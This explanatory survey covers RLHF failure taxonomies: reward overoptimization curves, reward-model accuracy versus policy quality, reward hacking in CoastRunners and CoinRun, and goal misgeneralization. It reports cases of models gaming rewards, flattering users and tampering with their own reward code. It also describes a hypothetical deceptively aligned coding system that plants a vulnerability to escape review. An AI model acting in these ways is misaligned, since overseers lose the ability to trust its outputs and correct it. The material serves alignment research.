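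The link between the reward model and evaluation depends on the assumption that a model fitted to raters' choices is a suitable target for the chatbot's eventual use. Reward models typically predict only 60% to 75% of held-out choices correctly, and nobody knows how much of the shortfall comes from noise in the labels. In 2023, Lambert and Calandra called this link central to solving the mismatch and noted that researchers had given it relatively little attention.

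The link between the policy and evaluation depends on developers' assumption that their tests measure what users need. A popular test at the time measured how often a chatbot beat its rivals in comparisons, on prompts that its own developers could choose. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the mismatch but is where it is easiest to see, since anyone can plot benchmark scores against reward during training. One of their examples, that chatbots do better when told to "take a deep breath", is weak evidence that training and evaluation are misaligned, because language models were sensitive to the wording of prompts before RLHF.

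These weights are the authors' judgement. Measuring two of the links would not settle the third, either. If two pairs of scores have correlations $\rho_{12}$ and $\rho_{23}$, the correlation between the remaining pair can lie anywhere in the range

$$\rho_{12}\rho_{23} \pm \sqrt{(1-\rho_{12}^2)(1-\rho_{23}^2)}$$

With two correlations of 0.7, which most researchers would consider strong, the third can be anything from −0.02 to 1.

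A mismatch in this sense also requires a mistaken belief. Lambert and Calandra note that pretraining has a similar gap, because its loss scores single tokens while evaluators judge whole answers. That gap does less harm because few people treat the pretraining loss as a direct measure of a chatbot's quality, as they do with reward. Two teams could therefore train identical policies against identical reward models, and only the team that relied on the reward to decide when to stop would have the problem. Classifications of faults don't usually depend on what developers believe, but this one is useful in practice because each category corresponds to a correlation that developers can check.

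### How far the reward can rise before quality falls

The best-known measurement of a mismatch predates the paper. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how true quality changes as a policy's proxy reward rises. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

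The team optimized policies against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself does not change. The other method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. For both, the team measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the starting policy's. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. The gold reward, with the starting policy's average set to zero, followed

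$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors count against it.

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning, the gold reward is 1.45 at $d = 2$. It peaks at 1.79 when $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d = 0$, which gives $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, or a KL divergence of about 20. By $d = 9$ the gold reward has dropped to 1.09, and at about $d = 12.2$ the policy is no better than when training began. Because the proxy reward rises the whole time, a developer watching only the proxy reward would see no reason to stop.

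Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect because gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the maximum gold reward from 1.79 to 3.09. In the reinforcement learning experiments, one value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of all sizes, while $\beta$ changed smoothly with size. A team can therefore use small reward models to estimate how far it can safely optimize against a larger one.

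Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-$n$ formula, which the team settled on after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods.

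The KL penalty did not repair the mismatch in these experiments. At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with a penalty had higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no better gold reward. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cautions that this result may depend on its training settings. The larger policy did not overoptimize more, either. Gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

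Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the gold reward. Selecting answers by proxy reward then also selects for high noise, so each extra point of proxy reward brings only two-thirds of a point of gold reward on average, but never a loss. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must grow in the direction optimization pushes the policy.

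Lambert and Calandra cite the curve under the link between the reward model and the policy. It could also go under the link between the reward model and evaluation, because the curve falls on answers where the proxy and gold models disagree, and policy training merely leads to those answers. The experiment involves both links, as would most real cases of overoptimization.

### Whether accuracy predicts the finished policy

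Training a policy is expensive, so developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of labeled comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

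For each pair, they wanted the policy regret, the performance lost by training against the proxy instead of the true reward. An exact calculation requires the best possible policy at a given KL divergence, which nobody can find, so they compared two trained policies:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from training runs that are identical except that one uses the proxy reward and the other uses the true reward. If training on the true reward gains 2 points and training on the proxy gains 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, and the proxy-trained policy has missed a quarter of the possible gain.

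The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 under best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 under PPO. Accuracy is therefore informative, but policies trained on similarly accurate reward models could differ considerably. Wen and colleagues also ranked the most accurate proxy's policy among the nine and averaged the reciprocals of its ranks. Under PPO the average was 0.52, where 1 would mean that the policy always came first and 0.5 that it always came second.

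How well benchmark accuracy predicts results also depends on which comparisons the benchmark contains. Accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones was the most informative for best-of-$n$, while for PPO it was accuracy at telling very good answers from middling ones, probably because PPO pushes the policy further toward answers with high rewards. Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted mathematics results fairly well under best-of-$n$ (0.61) but hardly at all under PPO (0.15). The paper suggests that different kinds of prompts affect each other during PPO training.

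Randomly flipped labels create an unusually simple kind of error, whereas real reward models have systematic faults, such as a preference for length, so 0.61 may be optimistic. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide a more realistic test in *RewardBench 2*. On most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results under best-of-16 sampling. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

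Nine of the 17 reward models were decent, built from the same model family as the policy, and trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but every resulting policy averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The rank correlation between the nine models' benchmark scores and PPO results is about −0.3, which is compatible with no relationship for so few models. The table shows some of the nine alongside two from outside the group.

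| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, highest score of the nine | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same family, second-highest score | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same family, second-lowest score | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same family, lowest score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same family, deliberately bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Different starting model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

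The two result columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The benchmark did identify the bad reward models, whose policies did worse. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient. They report the best checkpoint of each PPO run across several settings, which hides any later decline from overoptimization. Nine reward models that look equally good by this measure might still differ in how soon a team would have to stop training.

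The last row shows the clearest mismatch. This reward model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and gave the best results under best-of-16 sampling, but PPO training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The reward model and the policy came from different starting models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. A link can evidently fail because two parts fit together poorly, even when each works well elsewhere.

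A reward model can also choose the right answer for bad reasons, and measuring its accuracy doesn't reveal this. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out a judgement before choosing an answer. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The team used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

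Lai and colleagues then looked at the written judgements. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model might correctly choose a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly, but give the reply's bulleted list as the reason, and a policy trained on that judgement could learn to write lists.

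The two reward models differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove the cause, but a training experiment is more convincing. The team rewarded one model only when both its choice and its reason were right, and rewarded another whenever its choice was right. The two models were almost equally accurate on the same benchmark (76.3% and 75.5%), but 29% of the first model's correct choices had bad reasons, compared with 47% of the second's. Policies trained with reward models of the first kind did better. One caveat is that Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them, although the team checked its decisions against those of human annotators.

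Better benchmarks can narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with results under best-of-$n$ and PPO than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-$n$ results better than it predicts PPO results in both *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and *RewardBench 2*. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly always picks the best one available. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this through reward variance, the variance of the reward across answers that the current policy is likely to write.

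If the answers that the policy is likely to write all have nearly the same reward, training gets little signal from the reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Bringing the rewards of the likely answers ten times closer together cuts $V$ by a factor of 100 and multiplies this minimum time by about 4.6. Rescaling all the rewards does not solve the problem if the large differences in reward occur only for answers that the policy almost never writes.

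To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others to imitate it. They made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. The five trained models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, yet the sixth raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the training prompts, one of the five worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

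After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy on answers from other models had a correlation of −0.51, but this figure comes from a handful of reward models, one of which the team had designed to be accurate and slow, so it is no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models. The best reward model also differed from one starting policy to another, which fits the result for the Llama-based reward model in *RewardBench 2*.

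Low reward variance and overoptimization both fall under the mismatch between the reward model and the policy, but they call for nearly opposite responses. A team whose policy has overoptimized should have stopped training earlier, while a team with low reward variance may need to train longer or find a reward model whose scores for likely answers differ more. A developer who knows only that the mismatch is between the reward model and the policy can't tell which response is needed.

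Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors in the reward help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one, training on the true reward first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer and then stalls. If a faulty reward model scores the mediocre answer at −1 instead, the policy moves directly to the best answer.

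They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. An adjusted measure, which ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers all score below the policy's current average, usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation did not exceed 0.4 either.

A model can also learn only one of two objectives under RLVR, where a program gives the reward. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once and gave it half the reward for following just one. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. In such cases, rewarding the model only when it followed both instructions could teach it both. When the instructions were equally easy, both reward schemes usually worked.

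Rare errors are a different problem, because optimization can make them common. Suppose a reward model is right about every answer except one bad one, which the reference model writes once in 1,000 attempts. Only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs would include that answer, so measured accuracy could be 99.8%. But if the reward model scores it 3 points above all the others and the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 0.3$, the previous section's formula for the best policy gives that answer a probability of 96%, so regret is large even though the training error is small.

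This calculation describes the end point of training, but real training may stop long before then. Shang and colleagues prove for a simplified policy that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable answers have almost no effect over a limited training time. For the guarantee to hold, those answers must be exponentially rarer as training time increases. A reward model that is safe for a short run may therefore be unsafe for a long one, even though its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is the same.

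### What the three links leave out

None of the three links connects the preference data to the people who supplied it. Suppose raters like flattery. The reward model learns to predict their choices, the policy learns to flatter, and a new group of raters with the same taste prefers the new chatbot to the old one. All three links are sound even though the chatbot is sycophantic. For the same reason, most of the ten feedback problems in the 2023 catalogue by Casper and colleagues, such as raters who are careless or cannot judge a difficult task, have no obvious place in the account.

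Lambert and Calandra do call for research into why some preference datasets produce better models than others, and they connect data collection with the link between the reward model and evaluation. But by this standard, data is good if the resulting models do well in evaluations, which leaves open whether the raters' choices reflected what they wanted or what was good for them. In their conclusion, they concede that one could blame all the mismatches on the lack of a formal objective for human preferences. They set this aside because the existing objective works well enough to be worth improving.

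The amount of data also limits what the other parts can achieve, even when every label is correct. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on the improvement that $M$ comparisons can support when the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point. The ceiling is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

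With 3,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is about 8, so letting the policy move much further than 8 brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. With 300,000, it is 12.6. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only about 25%. In practice the ceiling is lower, because a comparison made for one prompt may be irrelevant to another. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Gao and colleagues had also varied the amount of data but found no clean rule for its effect. A team that sees quality fall as reward rises may thus have a good training algorithm but too few comparisons, which would count as a mismatch between reward model and policy under the three links.

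This taxonomy also has no category for bad behavior that no existing measure detects. It defines a mismatch as a disagreement between two measures, so a model that scores well on all of them has none. Such a model could still behave badly, either because every measure misses the same problem or because the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. If someone later builds a test that exposes the behavior, the problem becomes a mismatch between the policy and evaluation.

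The experiments that support the account cannot reveal this kind of failure. Gao, Wen, Razin, Shang, Aouad and their colleagues all used a reward model to define true quality. This let them measure exactly how far a proxy departs from true quality, but it also made whatever the chosen reward model scores highly good by definition. If the gold model in the overoptimization experiments had given high scores to confident falsehoods, a policy that learned to produce them would have counted as a success.

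## Dividing the problems by type of failure

General surveys of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, cover game-playing agents and recommender systems as well as chatbots. Many of these systems have no human raters or reward model, so the surveys cannot classify problems by stage of RLHF. Several instead divide problems into two types of failure, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the model learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training and competently pursues it when the situation changes. This category includes bad behavior that no measurement during training could have revealed, which a classification by mismatched objectives leaves out.

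### Causes, amplifiers and symptoms

"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey", which is still being updated, sets four objectives for AI systems: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). It describes misalignment in layers, each of which sorts problems by a different criterion.

| Layer | Entries | Basis for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | Reward hacking; goal misgeneralization | How training produced the fault |
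| Misalignment from feedback | Limits of human feedback; limits of reward modeling | Where the fault entered the pipeline |
| Double edge components | Situational awareness; broadly scoped goals; mesa-optimization objectives; access to more resources | What makes a fault more harmful |
| Misaligned behaviors | Power-seeking; untruthful output; deceptive alignment and manipulation; collectively harmful behavior; violations of ethics | What an observer sees |
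| Dangerous capabilities | Hacking computer systems, escaping containment and others | What the model is able to do |

A single failure can appear in most of these rows. Suppose a chatbot praises a bad business plan because its raters liked praise. The cause is reward hacking, the limits of human feedback made it possible, and the user sees untruthful output. If the chatbot can also work out what this user hopes to hear, that situational awareness makes the flattery more effective. Anyone who counted entries across the layers to find the most common problems would count this failure four times.

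The feedback layer repeats part of the division by training stage, since its two entries match the first two headings in the catalogue by Casper and colleagues. Among the problems under the other two headings, the failure of policies trained with perfectly correct rewards is classed as goal misgeneralization, and power-seeking is listed among the behaviors. Others, such as the difficulty of optimizing a policy at all, have no obvious place. The feedback layer also overlaps with the failure modes above it, because a policy that hacks its reward usually does so by exploiting the limits of the reward model.

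The survey calls its amplifiers "double edge components" because they make a system both more useful and more dangerous. A model with situational awareness knows what it is, where it is running and how people may react to it, which helps it both understand requests and deceive. Broadly scoped goals extend over long periods and open-ended tasks. The survey acknowledges that some of the amplifiers are speculative, and describes access to websites and real-world actions as something future systems may gain. That description is out of date, since companies now sell agents with this access.

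Mesa-optimization is harder to accept as only an amplifier. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, which may differ from the training objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) treats mesa-optimization as one possible cause of goal misgeneralization, which can also occur without it. The paper adds that a mesa-optimizer with the right objective could still pursue that objective by unwanted means, such as making self-fulfilling predictions. Mesa-optimization could therefore go in the first layer or the third.

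The list of behaviors includes cases that have nothing to do with human feedback. In one, simulated organisms evolved the ability to tell a test from their normal environment, and reproduced more slowly during tests. Another is GPT-3.5's limited ability to cooperate in repeated games. The survey also cites 2023 tests in which language models tended to suggest power-seeking actions, and did so more after RLHF. The entries also overlap. The survey lists sycophancy under untruthful output, then describes untruthful output as an early sign of manipulation, a separate entry.

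Symptoms have the advantage that an observer can record them without a theory of their cause. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a benchmark for predicting a model's misbehavior from its training data, uses symptoms alone, with a one-line behavioral description for each of 16 failure modes. Its ten harmful fine-tuning datasets each contain examples of one failure mode in one subject area, and six benign datasets of 1,000 verified questions and answers serve as controls. But a behavioral definition does not guarantee that a failure can be measured. For harmful compliance, one of the 16 modes, some combinations of model and dataset gave no usable responses, and the benchmark excludes that mode from the averages across failure modes that it uses to compare models.

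The RICE survey divides research on training to match its two failure modes. Learning from feedback covers how to reward a model's behavior on a given set of inputs. Learning under distribution shift covers whether good behavior persists when the inputs change. The survey relates these headings roughly to outer misalignment (a fault in the training objective) and inner misalignment (a fault in what the model learned from that objective), but it avoids those terms because researchers use them in different senses. Chatbots trained with RLHF receive unfamiliar prompts every day, but the survey places RLHF under learning from feedback, so a reader could conclude that its only problems come from badly chosen rewards.

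### A boat that circled for points

The standard example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play it. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, and ahead of the other boats if they can, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark.

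The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It steered in a large circle, timed to knock over each target just as it reappeared. On average it scored 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

This evidence comes from one agent in one game, so it shows that a well-trained agent can fail this way but not how often agents do. The comparison with people is also loose, because people trying to win a race are not trying to collect as many points as possible.

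DeepMind (2020) explains the circling as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal that is hard to reach by chance. Some shaping rewards are safe in the sense that they cannot change which policy is best. These are called potential-based, and have the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a move, $\Phi$ assigns a number to each situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose that $\Phi$ is the distance covered along the course and that there is no discount, so $\gamma = 1$. A boat that moves forward ten meters earns 10 points and loses them again when it returns, so a full circle earns nothing. The targets in the lagoon paid out on every lap, which made circling the best policy for points.

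This explanation suggests a fix that doesn't change the learning algorithm, but it assumes that the shaping reward supplements a reward for finishing. In OpenAI's description, hitting targets was the way to score. A safe shaping reward would have stopped the circling, but the agent would still have needed some reward for finishing the race.

OpenAI suggested several remedies, including demonstrations by human players and human feedback on the agent's runs. It thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to prevent the circling. That is plausible for the boat game, because anyone can see within seconds that the boat is on fire in a lagoon instead of racing. RLHF applies human feedback to chatbots, but their faults are harder to see, and the reward model is another proxy they can exploit.

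### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, the only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which matches what the designers want. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

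The training levels rewarded both goals equally. Suppose the coin lies away from the end in a share $\alpha$ of the levels. An agent that always runs to the end then earns, on average, at most $10\alpha$ fewer points per level than one that seeks the coin. With $\alpha = 0$ the two agents earn the same, and which goal the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn. With $\alpha = 0.02$ the difference is at most 0.2 points. Yet when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often, and more randomization increased this further.

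*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be. Agents that had seen coins throughout the rightmost fifth of the level found coins anywhere. A maze game needed more variety. In training, the agent's reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go there. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. The variety needed evidently depends on the task, which makes it harder to choose prompts for training a chatbot.

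The trained CoinRun agents were not completely indifferent to the coin, since they missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would. To test whether the agents had learned to move right or to reach the wall, the team made the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through.

PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The same training run had thus produced one wrong goal in the policy and a different one in the critic. Langosco and colleagues conclude that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right values. PPO-based RLHF also trains a critic, so checking the critic's estimates would not be enough to establish what a chatbot's policy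 had learned.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't match the right one perfectly during training. In another game, the agent collected keys and earned rewards only for opening chests with them. After training in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, it was tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Keys were more frequent than rewards, so they were easier for the agent to learn from.

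Another maze experiment shows that whether an agent has learned the wrong goal depends on what its designers intended. The agent learned to reach a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was compatible with wanting the agent to seek either lines or yellow objects, and the agent's choice is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

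Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from plain incompetence with a formal definition. For the path $\tau$ that a policy takes in a new situation, they compare two explanations:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$, is the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals with weights $\eta(R)$. The second is its probability if a device is following some fixed rule $d$ without any goal. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is larger on average. In a simple grid world, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent to paths toward the wrong square, and 0.07 to the paths of a policy that got lost. However, the team constructed these paths to fit the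 categories, and acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. For a chatbot, it would require listing the possible goals and assigning each a sensible weight, which nobody can do.

Evidence from language models is thinner. The clearest parallel is in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). As with the coin, the researchers arranged a coincidence on purpose, by training models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every label was correct, but the models learned to choose by position, and their behavior also changed on kinds of questions not included in the training.

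*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) relays a conjecture that goal misgeneralization might explain why InstructGPT, a model that people used, gave competent answers to questions its developers did not intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. But those developers, Ouyang and colleagues, told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, so the rewards themselves may have favored such answers.

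### Wrong instructions and incomplete ones

Google DeepMind uses the same two types in its safety plan for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) first separates four areas of risk. In misuse, a user intends to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system did not know it would cause, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people and systems. Shah, Irpan and colleagues warn that the four areas overlap and leave gaps, and they concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

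The paper attributes misalignment to two sources, specification gaming (its term for reward hacking) and goal misgeneralization. It counts the training data as part of the specification, along with the reward function. In specification gaming, the specification is wrong because it gives the system an incentive that conflicts with what the designers want. In goal misgeneralization, the specification is incomplete because several goals fit it on the training data but differ elsewhere. This way of drawing the distinction is more useful than most because a developer can ask whether a dataset is wrong or incomplete before training anything.

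It also leads to two lines of work. Against wrong specifications, the plan relies on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge outputs that are too hard to judge alone. Two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Against incomplete specifications, it relies on robust training, which means finding situations where the model is likely to fail and adding them to the training data. The CoinRun agents already received correct rewards, so better oversight in the same situations would not have helped them. Training the boat in more varied situations would not have helped if it had kept earning the same rewards for hitting the targets.

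In their examples, though, Shah and colleagues seldom choose between a fault in training and a fault in the model. They list possible reasons for five scenarios of misalignment under the headings "incorrect inputs" and "flawed cognition", and four of the five have an entry under both. In the scenario on sycophancy, a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. Under "incorrect inputs", they list raters giving better feedback to answers that matched their views. Under "flawed cognition", they list a part of the model that infers the user's opinion, which then affects the verdict. Both explanations can be true of the same model, because one is about its training and the other is about what it learned.

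The paper uses both sources again to explain deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not want, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. In its example, a system earns rewards for code changes that reviewers accept and deploy. It learns to pursue accepted changes instead of good code, and once its developers give it more permissions, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. According to Shah and colleagues, deceptive alignment requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, and enough capability to plan. They consider the planning very likely as models improve, and specification gaming very common. They are least certain about goal misgeneralization that leads to harmful long-term goals, which no one had observed as of 2025 and which they rate between very unlikely and plausible.

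### Whether one type leads to the other

The two classic experiments show that each type can occur alone. The boat circled in the game it had trained on, so its situation had not changed, and the CoinRun agents had a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which uses the same division, points out that a model can also have both problems, if its designers specify the goal imperfectly and the model then generalizes badly from what they specified. This leaves open whether the two are statistically independent, or whether a model that has hacked its reward is more likely to go wrong in new situations.

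The best evidence for a connection is an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), which Shah and colleagues describe as a combination of the two types. Models were trained in environments that rewarded minor forms of gaming, such as sycophancy. In a later environment, some of them went further, though only occasionally, and tampered with their own code to change their reward function. The training specification was wrong because it rewarded flattery, and what the models learned from it carried over to an action that the flattery tasks had not contained.

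Work on emergent misalignment, in which a language model becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, supports the same conclusion. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers have built datasets for studying this effect from harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and reward hacking. If examples of cheating can change a model's behavior well beyond the tasks in which it cheated, a faulty reward can lead to misgeneralization. The paper also notes, however, that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safety training. Some of the broader change may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, so showing that reward hacking is the cause requires a comparison with harmless fine-tuning of the same length.

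A link between the types would affect how often they occur together, which matters for any danger that requires both. Suppose half of all training runs contain reward hacking and one in ten produces a model that generalizes badly. If the two are unrelated, one run in 20 has both problems. If bad generalization occurs only in runs with reward hacking, one run in ten has both. In the second case, multiplying separate probabilities for the factors in deceptive alignment would underestimate its risk by half.

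The connection also blurs the classification, because researchers put reward tampering in different categories. Leike and colleagues listed it under reward hacking in 2018, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests it can count as a form of goal misgeneralization. The practical conclusion for people who train models depends less on the label. Removing opportunities to cheat from training may prevent some misbehavior elsewhere, but the CoinRun agents show that a training environment without them is not enough.

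### Capable models and ordinary defects

Dividing problems by type of failure highlights risks that grow as models improve. Goal misgeneralization gets worse as an agent becomes more competent, whereas an agent that merely fails to cope in a new situation can cause only accidents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* illustrates the difference with an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores them. Better predictions make the agent less clumsy in unfamiliar surroundings, but they also help it plan more effectively toward the wrong result if the scores are systematically biased. A team that measured only whether the agent still functioned in new situations would record the better planning as progress.

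The same concern applies to agents built on language models, which take many actions before anyone checks the outcome. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that training on feedback may reward the appearance of a correct result, and that a small difference between the intended and learned goals can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. One proposed remedy is a process reward model, which scores each step of a model's reasoning, not just the final answer. The evidence for such models comes mainly from mathematics, where someone can check a single step on its own. An agent with the wrong goal might take a long series of steps that all look reasonable, and nobody has shown that scoring those steps would reveal the error.

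Another remedy changes the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that maximizing average reward over a fixed set of situations can lead to goal misgeneralization. If one CoinRun level in 10,000 has its coin somewhere other than the end, an agent that misses it loses only 0.001 points per level on average. The alternative is to minimize the agent's largest regret in any situation, where regret is the difference between the best reward it could have earned and the reward it did earn. An agent that misses the coin in that one level has a regret of 10 points there, so training concentrates on that level. The early results were promising, but the method did not always prevent goal misgeneralization. To use it for a chatbot, developers would also need raters who can recognize a good answer in the unusual situations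 the method selects.

The two types are less helpful to a developer with a faulty chatbot. Reward hacking may call for different raters, more comparisons, a larger reward model or a stronger KL penalty, and the label does not indicate which. A reward model that misgeneralizes from correct comparisons is also hard to classify, because the reward model's fault is one of generalization but the policy's resulting behavior is reward hacking. Classifying problems by training stage puts these possible repairs under separate headings, though it cannot always identify the right one.

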